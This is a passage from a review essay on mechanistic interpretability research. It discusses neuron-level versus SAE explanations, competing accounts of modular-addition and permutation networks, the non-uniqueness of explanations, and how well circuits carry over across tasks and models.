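| Whether a description can replace a neuron | Removed the neuron's strong activations and put in values simulated from the description | Recovered 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired |

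They also wrote texts, from the descriptions alone, that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

The 95 per cent is the least impressive of these figures. A judge who knows that a neuron responds to Colorado can easily tell a passage about Denver from a random one, but would find it harder to tell it from a passage about Utah. Good scores for descriptions also prove little by themselves, since Heap and colleagues had obtained them from random networks. The simulation is a better test because it measures whether the description preserves the neuron's effect on the rest of the network. But it covers only strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3 per cent, and a quarter of the repairable damage remained.

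Previous researchers had asked whether the texts that activate a neuron look alike. Tigges and colleagues instead asked which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped the activations that play the same part in the computation into *modes*. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

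Neurons had also done well in a direct comparison with SAEs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons were as sparse a set of units as SAE features, although sparsity was one of the main things SAEs were supposed to add. They also found that a circuit of about 100 neurons could control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject.

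### How many neurons a model needs

Goodfire's figure for weak activations came from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, turned the test around and asked how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token for their error to rise by no more than the same 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still went up:

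| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's own model also looked less sparse when the count included one expert that is always switched on, which Tigges and colleagues had left alone. Under Goodfire's rule, the model then kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons, rather than 7.8 per cent. Ranking that expert's neurons together with the others lowered the figure to 12 per cent for the same 2.9 per cent rise in error. In two other models, expert neurons seemed to respond to few different tokens largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai had not yet checked this in Goodfire's model and warned that the result might not hold there.

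Replacing SAE features with neurons will not make a complete explanation short. This is consistent with the claim that single neurons are readable, because an explanation can be clear in every part and still have many parts. It is also consistent with the finding of circuits of 100 neurons, because those circuits explain one contrast, such as "is" against "are", while the larger counts cover everything that goes into predicting a token.

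### What neurons write

In an Anthropic study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to a prompt about a password-cracking program and to another about the Gospels. The neuron's effect on the output shows what connects the two prompts. In both cases it makes "John" more likely, because the program is called John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel is John's. An automatic description of what activated the neuron did not mention the name.

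To read these outputs they used the J-lens, a tool from Anthropic. As *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis* explains, it relies on an average, over many prompts, of how small changes at one layer affect the end of the network:

token scores = W_U J_ℓ w

Here w is the neuron's output, J_ℓ is the averaged table of effects for layer ℓ, and W_U is the table the model uses to turn the final state of the stream into a score for each token. The neuron promotes the tokens with the highest scores.

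Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This suggests that a neuron's contribution at any given moment seldom has to be separated into unrelated concepts. The same neuron can still promote unrelated concepts in different contexts, which the 1 per cent figure does not count.

They also tested whether each layer represents things in its own way, as researchers had suspected. When they moved what a neuron writes in one layer to another, its meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers. If that is right, researchers can compare neurons from different layers directly, whereas with SAEs they normally have to train one for each layer and then match up the features.

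Facts were spread across more neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them stood for concepts related to the fact. This fits neither the old view that each concept has its own neuron nor the view that networks use a code people can't read.

The reading tool needs more testing. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens did worse than an older, simpler tool at all 11 layers tested, and often ranked the correct answer thousands of places down. GPT-2 is much smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, so the J-lens may not fail in the same way on the larger model. The experiments in which Shone and Dunlap moved outputs or switched neurons off are more reassuring than the readings, because they measure effects on the model.

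Neurons did reasonably well as practical tools. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text without labelled examples. This worked better than keyword searches but usually worse than trained classifiers. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods. SAE features had also done worse than simple classifiers, so this kind of test gives little reason to prefer neurons or SAE features over the other.

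### How other researchers responded

Cammarata's essay drew far more attention than most work in the field. One researcher called it the most important AI paper of the year, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman was particularly interested in the work when OpenAI, which he runs, discussed buying or working with Goodfire.

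Established interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. According to *Media Monitor*, Potts told *MIT Technology Review* that the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly, and Hilton thought it gave the public an unrealistic idea of how much the field understands. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken the claims too far, and said it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

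Potts's description was fair for parts of the October essay, but it fits the November studies less well because they include interventions and numbers that other people can check. Nanda's point is harder to answer, because someone who never thought the choice of unit was the main obstacle has no reason to be much more hopeful now that neurons look cleaner.

Another reader, testingthewaters (2026), asked which texts the results came from. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, they argued that explanations are most useful on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested trying jailbreaks, gibberish, new patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, and the rare tokens known to make models behave strangely. A weak activation that hardly matters on ordinary text might matter a great deal on one of these inputs.

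### A correction or another change of vocabulary

A correction in science normally explains why the old evidence was misleading and keeps what was sound in it. For vision models, the return to neurons looks like such a correction. Cammarata gives a specific account of what went wrong in InceptionV1, and the retrained networks behaved as that account predicts. The field's best findings about vision are unaffected, because the curve detectors were always neurons. The findings about induction heads are also unaffected, because the dispute is about neurons in MLPs, not attention heads.

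It is too early to say that researchers have found the right parts of language models to study. They changed how they judge the parts at the same time as they changed which parts they study. In 2023, a rater looked at texts and tried to say what they had in common. In 2026, researchers gave most weight to strong activations, looked at what a neuron writes to the rest of the network, and had AI agents that could run experiments on it. SAE features might also have looked better if judged this way. In addition, three years of findings are described in terms of SAE features, and most have yet to be restated in terms of neurons. If they never are, the field will have lost much of that work, as one would expect when its vocabulary is unsettled.

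A clear advantage of neurons is that they come with the network, so two people studying the same model will always have the same list. This removes the problem Paulo and Belrose found and makes claims much easier to check. But the microprocessor's transistors were also a fixed list, and knowing all of them did not explain how the chip worked.

The most useful experiment would have the same judges explain neurons, SAE features and random directions from one language model, using the same tools and texts and without knowing which was which. The judges would then predict the effect of removing each one. If neurons matched SAE features on these predictions and clearly beat random directions, it would be hard to argue that the field had only lowered its standards. If all three did about equally well, the explanations would reflect the judges more than the model.

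Researchers could also repeat Cammarata's experiment on size with language models, using unrelated facts. Superposition predicts that small models will put these facts on the same neurons, while Cammarata's account predicts that they will learn broader concepts or forget facts. Third, researchers could take SAE features that have passed causal tests and work out which neurons produce them. If they succeeded, the years of work on SAEs would prove to have been an indirect route to the same mechanisms. If the features matched no recognisable group of neurons but still predicted the model's behaviour better than neurons did, the return to neurons would itself need correcting.

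## Are rival explanations of the same network reconciled?

Researchers who agree on which parts of a network to study can still disagree about what those parts compute. The best record of such disagreements comes from *modular addition*, a task so simple that several groups have explained nearly identical networks. It is the arithmetic of a clock face, where 5 + 9 is 2 because the count starts again after 12. The network receives two whole numbers, a and b, each smaller than a fixed number n, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by n.

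### The clock algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on this task with n = 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The networks soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, their accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*. Memorising the training pairs would not have helped with the rest, so the networks must have learned a general method.

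Nanda and colleagues took one of these networks apart to find the method. It turns each number into an angle by multiplying it by w, where w is a whole multiple of 360°/n, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It then adds the angles with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score:

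score(c) = Σ_w cos(w(a + b − c))

The sum runs over the several values of w, or *frequencies*, that the network uses. A cosine is largest at 0° and at full turns, so the correct answer gets the highest score. On a clock face with w = 30°, the numbers 5 and 9 become 150° and 270°. They add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2. The scores for a few answers are:

| Answer c | Score with w = 30° | Score with w = 30° and w = 150° |
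|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −2 |

With one frequency, the right answer leads its neighbour by only 0.13. For n = 113 and the smallest possible w, the lead would be about 0.0015. A second frequency helps because it places the numbers around the circle in a different order, so an answer that is close to the right one at the first frequency can be far from it at the second. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies.

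The evidence for this explanation is unusually good. A weighted sum of the five cosine terms accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, and replacing the real scores with that sum cut the error to about a fifth of its original level. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network much worse, while removing everything else from the scores cut its error by 70 per cent. The researchers also measured how well the network would do at each stage of training using only these five frequencies. This measure began to improve before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped, so the jump followed a long period of gradual progress.

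### The pizza algorithm

A few months later, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two transformers trained with n = 59. One was a standard transformer and used the clock algorithm, while the other had its attention weights fixed at a constant value. The clock algorithm has to multiply numbers derived from a by numbers derived from b, and a transformer does this most easily when its attention varies with the input.

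The network with constant attention also placed the numbers on circles, but it took the average of the two points, which lies halfway between them, inside the circle. For any given answer, all the possible midpoints lie on one line through the centre. The network can therefore find the answer by working out which slice of the circle contains the midpoint, as if it were locating a piece of pepperoni on a pizza. The score is:

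score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. For 5 and 9 with w = 30°, it is |cos(−60°)|, or 0.5, so the correct answer scores 0.5 and its neighbour 0.43. For 1 and 7, it is |cos(−90°)|, or 0, because the numbers are opposite each other on the dial and their midpoint is the centre. Every answer then scores 0. The same happens with 2 and 8, although their sum is different. A circle with w = 60° puts 1 and 7 at the same point, which raises the factor to 1, but it gives the correct answer, 8, the same score as 2. The network has to combine several circles to handle such cases.

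No two numbers were exactly opposite in the networks that Zhong and colleagues studied, because 59 is odd, but many pairs were nearly opposite. The pizza network got 32.8 per cent of pairs right using only one of its circles and 91.4 per cent using three. Some of its other circles had exactly twice the frequency of a main circle, so numbers nearly opposite on the main circle almost coincided on the extra one.

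The two explanations make different predictions, and Zhong and colleagues tested them. When they left the pizza network with a single circle, it failed for particular differences between a and b, as the pizza formula implies. The clock network's accuracy did not depend on that difference. For each of three circles, the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the pizza network's scores, and the clock formula accounted for about 75 per cent.

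So the clock and the pizza are not really rivals, since each is a good account of its own network. Zhong and colleagues could even move from one to the other by mixing ordinary and constant attention:

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

M is the table of ordinary attention weights, J is a table of ones, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers set before training. As α rose, the trained networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks switched at a higher α. Some networks seemed to use one algorithm on some circles and the other on the rest.

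Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, had placed the numbers on clean circles by the strict measure that Zhong and colleagues used. Some of the others had arranged the numbers along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions, which the researchers left for future study. The two algorithms are therefore the best-understood solutions to modular addition, but they may not be the most common.

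### Two explanations of the same network

A more direct conflict arose over a larger family of tasks. In mathematics, a *group* is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third, so that every combination can be undone. The numbers on a clock face form a group under addition. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects, called *permutations*, also form a group, since one rearrangement followed by another is itself a rearrangement. The order in which two permutations are combined matters, and a network has to learn a table with 14,400 entries.

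Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve all such tasks with a generalised clock. Mathematicians can assign a square table of numbers, ρ(g), to each member g of a group, so that multiplying the tables gives the same results as combining the members. Such an assignment is a *representation* of the group. On this account, the network looks up the tables for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each answer:

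score(c) = tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹)

The trace, tr, is the sum of the numbers on a table's diagonal. It is largest when c is the correct answer, because the three tables then cancel out. For modular addition, the tables are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so Nanda and colleagues' formula is a special case. Chughtai and colleagues examined networks for seven groups and concluded that all the networks used this method, though which representations they used varied with the random starting weights.

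In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the set-up for permutations and came to a different conclusion. They found no sign that the networks multiplied tables, except in the simplest case, where each table is a single number. They thought the networks instead checked where individual objects end up.

Suppose someone rearranges five books on a shelf, then rearranges them again, and wants to know whether book 1 is now in place 5. It is if the first rearrangement moved book 1 to some place and the second moved the book in that place to place 5. A neuron can check this by adding two numbers:

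- The first rearrangement contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on whether it moves book 1 to place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5.
- The second contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on whether the book it moves to place 5 comes from place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5.

The numbers sum to zero when book 1 ends up in place 5, and only then. The neuron is active if the sum is positive, and a partner neuron with the signs reversed is active if the sum is negative. Twenty-five such checks, one for each combination of book and place, are enough to identify the whole permutation. The permutations that take book 1 to place 5 form a *coset*, and Stander and colleagues found neurons for several kinds of coset.

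Both groups had interventions to support their explanations. Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted cosets equally well. For instance, they proved that a network that counts shared cosets will produce scores that correlate with the traces. They also had evidence that favoured their own account. In 128 trained networks, they replaced the function that sets negative sums to zero with one that makes them positive. If what matters is whether a sum is zero, each neuron should then work better. The average error did fall, from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, which the theory of multiplied tables gives no reason to expect.

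### How the two explanations fitted together

A year later, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) argued that both explanations were incomplete. Both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly, and every network that Wu and colleagues examined fitted both descriptions. But neither team had explained precisely how the neurons combine to produce the answer. Chughtai and colleagues had not worked out how simple neurons could multiply tables of numbers. Stander and colleagues had not specified the neurons' numbers tightly enough, since many values that fit their description cancel in the right cases but also nearly cancel in wrong ones.

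Wu and colleagues found a structure that connects the two descriptions. The tables in these networks rearrange a small set of points. For permutations of five objects, the simplest set has five points, evenly spaced on a sphere in four dimensions. Each neuron handles one pair of points, and a complete circuit covers every pair. A neuron's input weights follow this pattern if and only if they fit both descriptions.

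The new account also explains why networks learn one representation much more often than another, although both use tables of the same size. Chughtai and colleagues had noticed this difference but could not explain it. Wu and colleagues showed that the more common representation needs only 5 points, while the other needs at least 10, so covering every pair takes 5² = 25 neurons for the first and at least 10² = 100 for the second. If findings accumulate, one would hope to see later work explain earlier observations in this way.

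Wu and colleagues then tested the accounts by using each one to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for each of 100 networks. Their own account guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks, while the coset account gave no useful guarantee for any. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a poor guarantee does not prove an explanation wrong, because turning an informal explanation into a calculation involves choices that may be too pessimistic. But many of the networks without a good guarantee departed from Wu and colleagues' account in identifiable ways, such as lacking neurons for certain pairs of points. The researchers therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks they studied.

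Wu and colleagues' most worrying result came from repeating the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset account could not fit. The results pointed in the same direction as before. An intervention can refute an explanation, but an explanation that passes the test gains little support if a wrong one would have passed too. If Wu and colleagues had relied on interventions alone, they might not have discovered how much was missing.

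### One template for the variants

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) went further and argued that clocks, pizzas and cosets are versions of one algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem breaks one problem about remainders into several smaller ones. To find 5 + 9 on a clock face, for example, one can divide 14 by 3, which leaves 2, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. Dividing 14 by 4 also leaves 2, so the answer must be 2, 6 or 10. The answer is therefore 2, the only number in both lists.

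Each list is a coset, a set of evenly spaced numbers. Such lists exist only if n has factors other than 1 and itself, and 59 and 113 are prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore defined an *approximate coset*, a set of numbers that are close together on the circle for a given frequency. With w = 30°, the neighbours of 2 on the clock face are 1 and 3. With w = 150°, the numbers go round the circle in the order 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1, 6, 11, 4, 9, 2, 7, so the neighbours of 2 are 9 and 7. If one group of neurons narrows the answer to 1, 2 or 3 and another narrows it to 9, 2 or 7, only 2 is left.

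They also calculated how many frequencies a network needs. If it picks m of them at random, the right answer will lead every other by more than δm, with a probability of at least ρ, as long as:

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 3.9 for n = 113, so four frequencies give at least an even chance of a lead above 0.4. For n = 1,000,000, it is 11.3, so 12 are enough. This number grows only with the logarithm of n. McCracken and colleagues trained networks for many values of n and found that the number of frequencies grew in much the same way, whether the network was a clock, a pizza or a plain MLP.

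In all three, the first-layer neurons also had nearly the same form, a wave in a plus a wave in b. In networks with up to four layers, the researchers could usually replace the neurons with idealised waves without losing accuracy. In the later layers of transformers, they had to add waves in a + b.

The template excludes some possibilities, such as a deep network that needs half of all possible frequencies to solve the task comfortably, but it covers so many networks that it might be too vague to explain any of them. It omits the difference that Zhong and colleagues used to tell their networks apart. The clock and pizza accounts are still needed to predict that a damaged pizza network will fail on nearly opposite numbers while a damaged clock network will not.

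The template is also less well supported for other groups. McCracken and colleagues studied only modular addition. For permutations, they relied on the coset account, which Wu and colleagues had already found incomplete. They conjectured that the template extends to all groups. They also do not know why a network with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings uses every possible frequency, while adding a layer or learned embeddings reduces the number to a handful.

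Later work has mostly supported the idea of a common structure. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) derives equations for the shapes that activations form inside these networks and shows that the pizza's flat disc is a projection of a doughnut-shaped surface. The shape depends on how the waves for a and b line up in the network's first layer. The paper concludes that universality probably holds for modular addition but does not go beyond that task. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) again describes what networks learn in terms of representations. It treats modular addition and exclusive or, a common logical operation, as members of one family, then covers groups in which order matters.

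Researchers have also begun to explain why training produces these solutions. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which structures win out because their random starting weights happened to be favourable. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) reuses the task, network and training procedure of Stander and colleagues and adds three new operations on permutations, such as applying a, then b, then the reverse of a. Three years after the first explanation, researchers are still working on the same networks and can compare their results directly, which is rare in interpretability.

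### When several explanations pass the same tests

These disputes ended fairly well because someone found a test or a structure that connected the explanations, but one may not always exist. An explanation is *identifiable* if the evidence allows only that explanation, up to trivial differences. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes two ways identifiability can fail.

The first is *underspecification*, where the data are too weak to choose between explanations. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) contains an example, though it was written for another purpose. It proves that three idealised networks for modular addition, built from different combinations of smooth and square waves, all almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons grows without limit. Researchers therefore cannot tell from perfect accuracy which kind of wave a real network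 uses, and have to look at its weights and activations.

Looking inside does not help as much with the second problem, *overdetermination*, where a network contains several mechanisms and each is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Here is an invented example. A network receives two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and should say yes if exactly one of them is 1. It has four neurons:

n₁ = A + B

n₂ = max(0, A + B − 1)

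n₃ = max(0, A − B)

n₄ = max(0, B − A)

output = ½n₁ − n₂ + ½n₃ + ½n₄

The network says yes if its output is above 0.25. The following table gives the output of the whole network and what is left if a researcher keeps only two of the neurons:

| A, B | Whole network | Only n₁ and n₂ | Only n₃ and n₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

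Either pair gives the right answer every time on its own. A researcher who found n₁ and n₂ would conclude that the network counts the ones and subtracts if there are two. Another who found n₃ and n₄ would conclude that it looks for one input without the other. The two circuits are equally small. Only a test of necessity would reveal a problem, since the network still works if either pair is missing.

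Méloux and colleagues searched for such cases systematically in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, they examined toy models exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations, even for networks with random weights. This is more serious than the disagreement over permutations. Two teams may disagree because one of them has missed something, but an exhaustive search misses nothing, so the criteria for accepting an explanation must be too loose. Finding a circuit that passes the usual tests is therefore weak evidence that it is the only one, especially if the researchers stopped looking once they had found it.

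Rival explanations of this kind can agree on every familiar input and disagree on a new one. Suppose A and B are both 0.6 in the invented network, a value it was never meant to receive. The whole network outputs 0.4, which means yes. The circuit with n₁ and n₂ also outputs 0.4, but the circuit with n₃ and n₄ outputs 0, so someone who had settled on the second circuit would predict the wrong answer.

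*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends different remedies for the two problems. Researchers can reduce underspecification by considering only certain kinds of explanation, such as simpler ones. For overdetermination, they need more thorough experiments. Removing the four neurons one at a time and then in pairs would reveal both mechanisms in the invented network, and the best explanation would include both. But the number of combinations grows very quickly with the size of a network, so nobody could try them all in a language model.

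### Agreement at a more abstract level

Some of the competing explanations may differ only in detail. Hu and colleagues point out that an explanation can stay the same at one level while the components that carry it out change. They cite two studies from 2024 in which the algorithms in language-model circuits stayed fairly constant across training, tasks or model sizes, even when different components implemented them. On this view, researchers who find many circuits for one behaviour have often described a single mechanism in too much detail. McCracken and colleagues similarly treated the clock and the pizza as two implementations of one algorithm.

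This is a good reply to part of the problem, since it seems harmless for two networks to use different neurons for the same step. But any two explanations of the same network will agree if they are made abstract enough. Both explanations of the invented network reduce to "it outputs yes if exactly one input is 1", which is just the task. The template of McCracken and colleagues is more stringent, in Kitcher's sense, because it predicts which inputs activate a neuron and roughly how many frequencies a network uses.

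A unique explanation may not be necessary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats explanations as simplified models built to answer particular questions about a network, so two of them can be equally good if they answer those questions equally well. That standard is sensible for monitoring a network on familiar inputs, but less reassuring for predicting what it will do in a new situation, where equally good explanations can make different predictions.

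### Why language models are harder

Stander and colleagues note that their networks were small, that they could run them on every possible input, and that each input had one right answer. Mathematicians had also long studied permutations, so tools for analysing the activations already existed. Even with these advantages, they found the project difficult and the result surprising. Nanda and colleagues note that their own analysis took a lot of manual work on a network with a single circuit, whereas larger models have many.

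The mathematics may be the hardest of these advantages to replace. Every team that explained these networks could get a list of possible mechanisms from group theory, and Wu and colleagues used it to prove how the two earlier accounts were related. No comparable theory exists for choosing between Mary and John at the end of a sentence. If two teams explained that behaviour differently, they would have no independent description of the task detailed enough to show whether their explanations were equivalent. They also could not list every sentence the model might receive, so they might miss a difference between the explanations.

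Disputes about language models can still end in agreement, as the one over induction heads and in-context learning largely did. But that dispute was about which attention heads matter, while the disputes over modular addition and permutations were about what the parts compute.

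## Do findings carry over to other tasks and other networks?

Modular addition is unusual because several groups trained and compared many similar networks on it. Most circuits in language models have each been studied in only one network. Wang and colleagues, for example, found the circuit for Mary and John in GPT-2 small, using one kind of sentence. If other models complete that kind of sentence with a different mechanism, or if GPT-2 handles similar tasks with unrelated circuits, researchers will have to start again for each model or task.

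### A sample of one

A circuit found in one model is a sample of one, and it is unclear what population of models it represents. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance by its architecture, starting weights and training data. Changing any of these produces another instance, which may not have the same circuit. Psychologists can at least try to choose representative people from the population they want to describe, but nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would be. Companies and researchers built the available models for their own purposes.

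It isn't even obvious what "the same circuit" means in another model. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 3 in layer 5 of one model has no special connection with head 3 in layer 5 of another. Trott lists five ways in which parts of two models could correspond:

- *Function.* They do the same job, wherever they are.
- *Position.* They are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
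- *Development.* They appear at the same point in training.
- *Relations.* They interact with other parts in the same way.
- *Configuration.* They occupy a similar region in the space of possible weights.

Only the first is strictly necessary, but the others can make a claim of sameness more convincing. Induction heads do well on most of them. They appear in models of many sizes, at similar relative depths and similar stages of training, and always work with a previous-token head.

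In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) distinguished instead between levels of description. Two networks may produce the same outputs, use the same algorithm, represent the same information, or have individual parts that do the same thing. A finding can carry over at one level but not at another.

### The timing and position of previous-token heads

Trott tested timing and position on previous-token heads in Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. There were nine versions of each size, which differed only in their random seed. Trott ran copies saved at 16 points in training on ten English stories and gave every head a score:

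R = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n

Here n is the number of tokens in a sentence, and A(i, i − 1) is the share of the head's attention at token i that goes to the previous token. A head that always put all its attention on the previous token would score 1.

The timing was very consistent. In all four sizes, the highest score began to rise after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, and a single curve accounted for 95 per cent of the variation across all the models. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher scores. Position was less consistent, with heads in the smallest models tending to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across sizes, there was only some tendency towards the middle layers. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports that the ability to resolve ambiguous words also developed on a regular schedule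 across seeds of the smallest Pythia model, but the layer with the key heads varied.

All of these models learned from the same data, so the shared timing may reflect the Pythia training runs as much as transformers in general. Trott measured where the heads attend but not whether they affect the model's predictions. Still, these differences are about the smallest two models can have, and they were enough to move the heads to another layer.

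### From one task to another

A circuit might also fail to carry over to another task in the same model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) wrote in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* that, in the worst case, a model would handle every task in its own way, and the circuits for all its tasks would together be no easier to understand than the whole model.

They first found the Mary-and-John circuit again in GPT-2 Medium, a larger model than the original. They then gave the model a task that looks quite different. The prompt describes, say, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil. The two circuits turned out to have similar steps:

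| Step | Mary and John | Coloured objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice | Mostly the same heads detect that "pencil" occurs twice |
| 2 | Inhibition heads turn attention away from "John" | "Content gatherer" heads indicate which object the question is about |
| 3 | Mover heads copy "Mary" | Mostly the same heads copy "blue" |

The tasks shared 25 of the 32 most important heads, or 78 per cent. Circuits for different tasks don't always overlap this much. In GPT-2 small, a circuit that other researchers had found for comparing years had essentially no overlap with the Mary-and-John circuit.

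GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6 per cent of the colours right. Merullo and colleagues noticed that the model's inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colours, including the right one. When they adjusted four heads to act as they do in the Mary-and-John circuit, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, and later heads changed as expected from that circuit. This is one of the best examples of researchers using a finding about one task to make a successful prediction about another.

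The overlap itself is weaker evidence than it looks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They removed each task's circuit and measured its *specificity gap*:

gap = loss of accuracy on the task − average loss when removing the other tasks' circuits

They also measured consistency, by asking how much of the circuit for a single example consists of parts that recur in at least half of the examples. The table gives the results for two automatic methods of finding circuits:

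| Unit | Recurring share of an example's circuit (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | 88.6% and 78.4% | 0.7 and 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% and 4.5% | 29.4 and 26.8 points |

When circuits were made of large units, such as MLP blocks, removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task nearly as much as removing its own circuit. So two tasks' circuits can overlap because every task needs the shared parts, even if the tasks don't share an algorithm. In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of those were whole MLP blocks. Circuits made of neurons were specific to a task, but the neurons in them changed from one example to the next. In the one model where Li and Subramani tried SAE features, the features behaved much like neurons.

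This undermines the 78 per cent figure more than it undermines Merullo and colleagues' conclusion that the tasks share an algorithm. They counted only attention heads, and their four-head repair supports that conclusion without relying on the count.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, shows that the effects of a group of neurons can be largely specific to one question. The experiment used questions that take two steps, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the activations they have when the model answers only the first step. In 28 of 32 cases across three small models, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "France". The same neurons also worked when Yavuz rephrased the question, but they had much weaker effects on other questions.

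Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that successful transfer can also be misleading. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27 per cent on questions about capital cities, and by 24 per cent on ten new ones. But giving the neurons their activations from a different question changed almost nothing, because those activations were nearly the same for every question. The result carried over because it had little to do with the content of the questions.

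A single task may not have a single circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for one variant of a task often fail on another, and the Mary-and-John task was among the clearest cases. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports more hopeful results from searches for circuits under five conditions. When researchers repeated the search, most connections found under only one condition did not reappear, but most of those found under all five did. With only the connections found under all five conditions, the probability of the correct answer was 72 to 107 per cent of its probability with the full circuit. Some of the variety among circuits is therefore probably noise from the search, but that would not explain why a circuit fails completely on a variant of its own task.

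### Through training and across sizes

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits for four simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The heads that filled particular roles in a circuit changed during training. In Pythia-160m, one head began working as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over such roles, and the model did not get worse at the task.

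To see whether the algorithm had changed as well, they divided the Mary-and-John circuit into three steps. For each step they calculated:

importance = effect of disabling the heads in the step / effect of disabling all the heads that could have contributed to it

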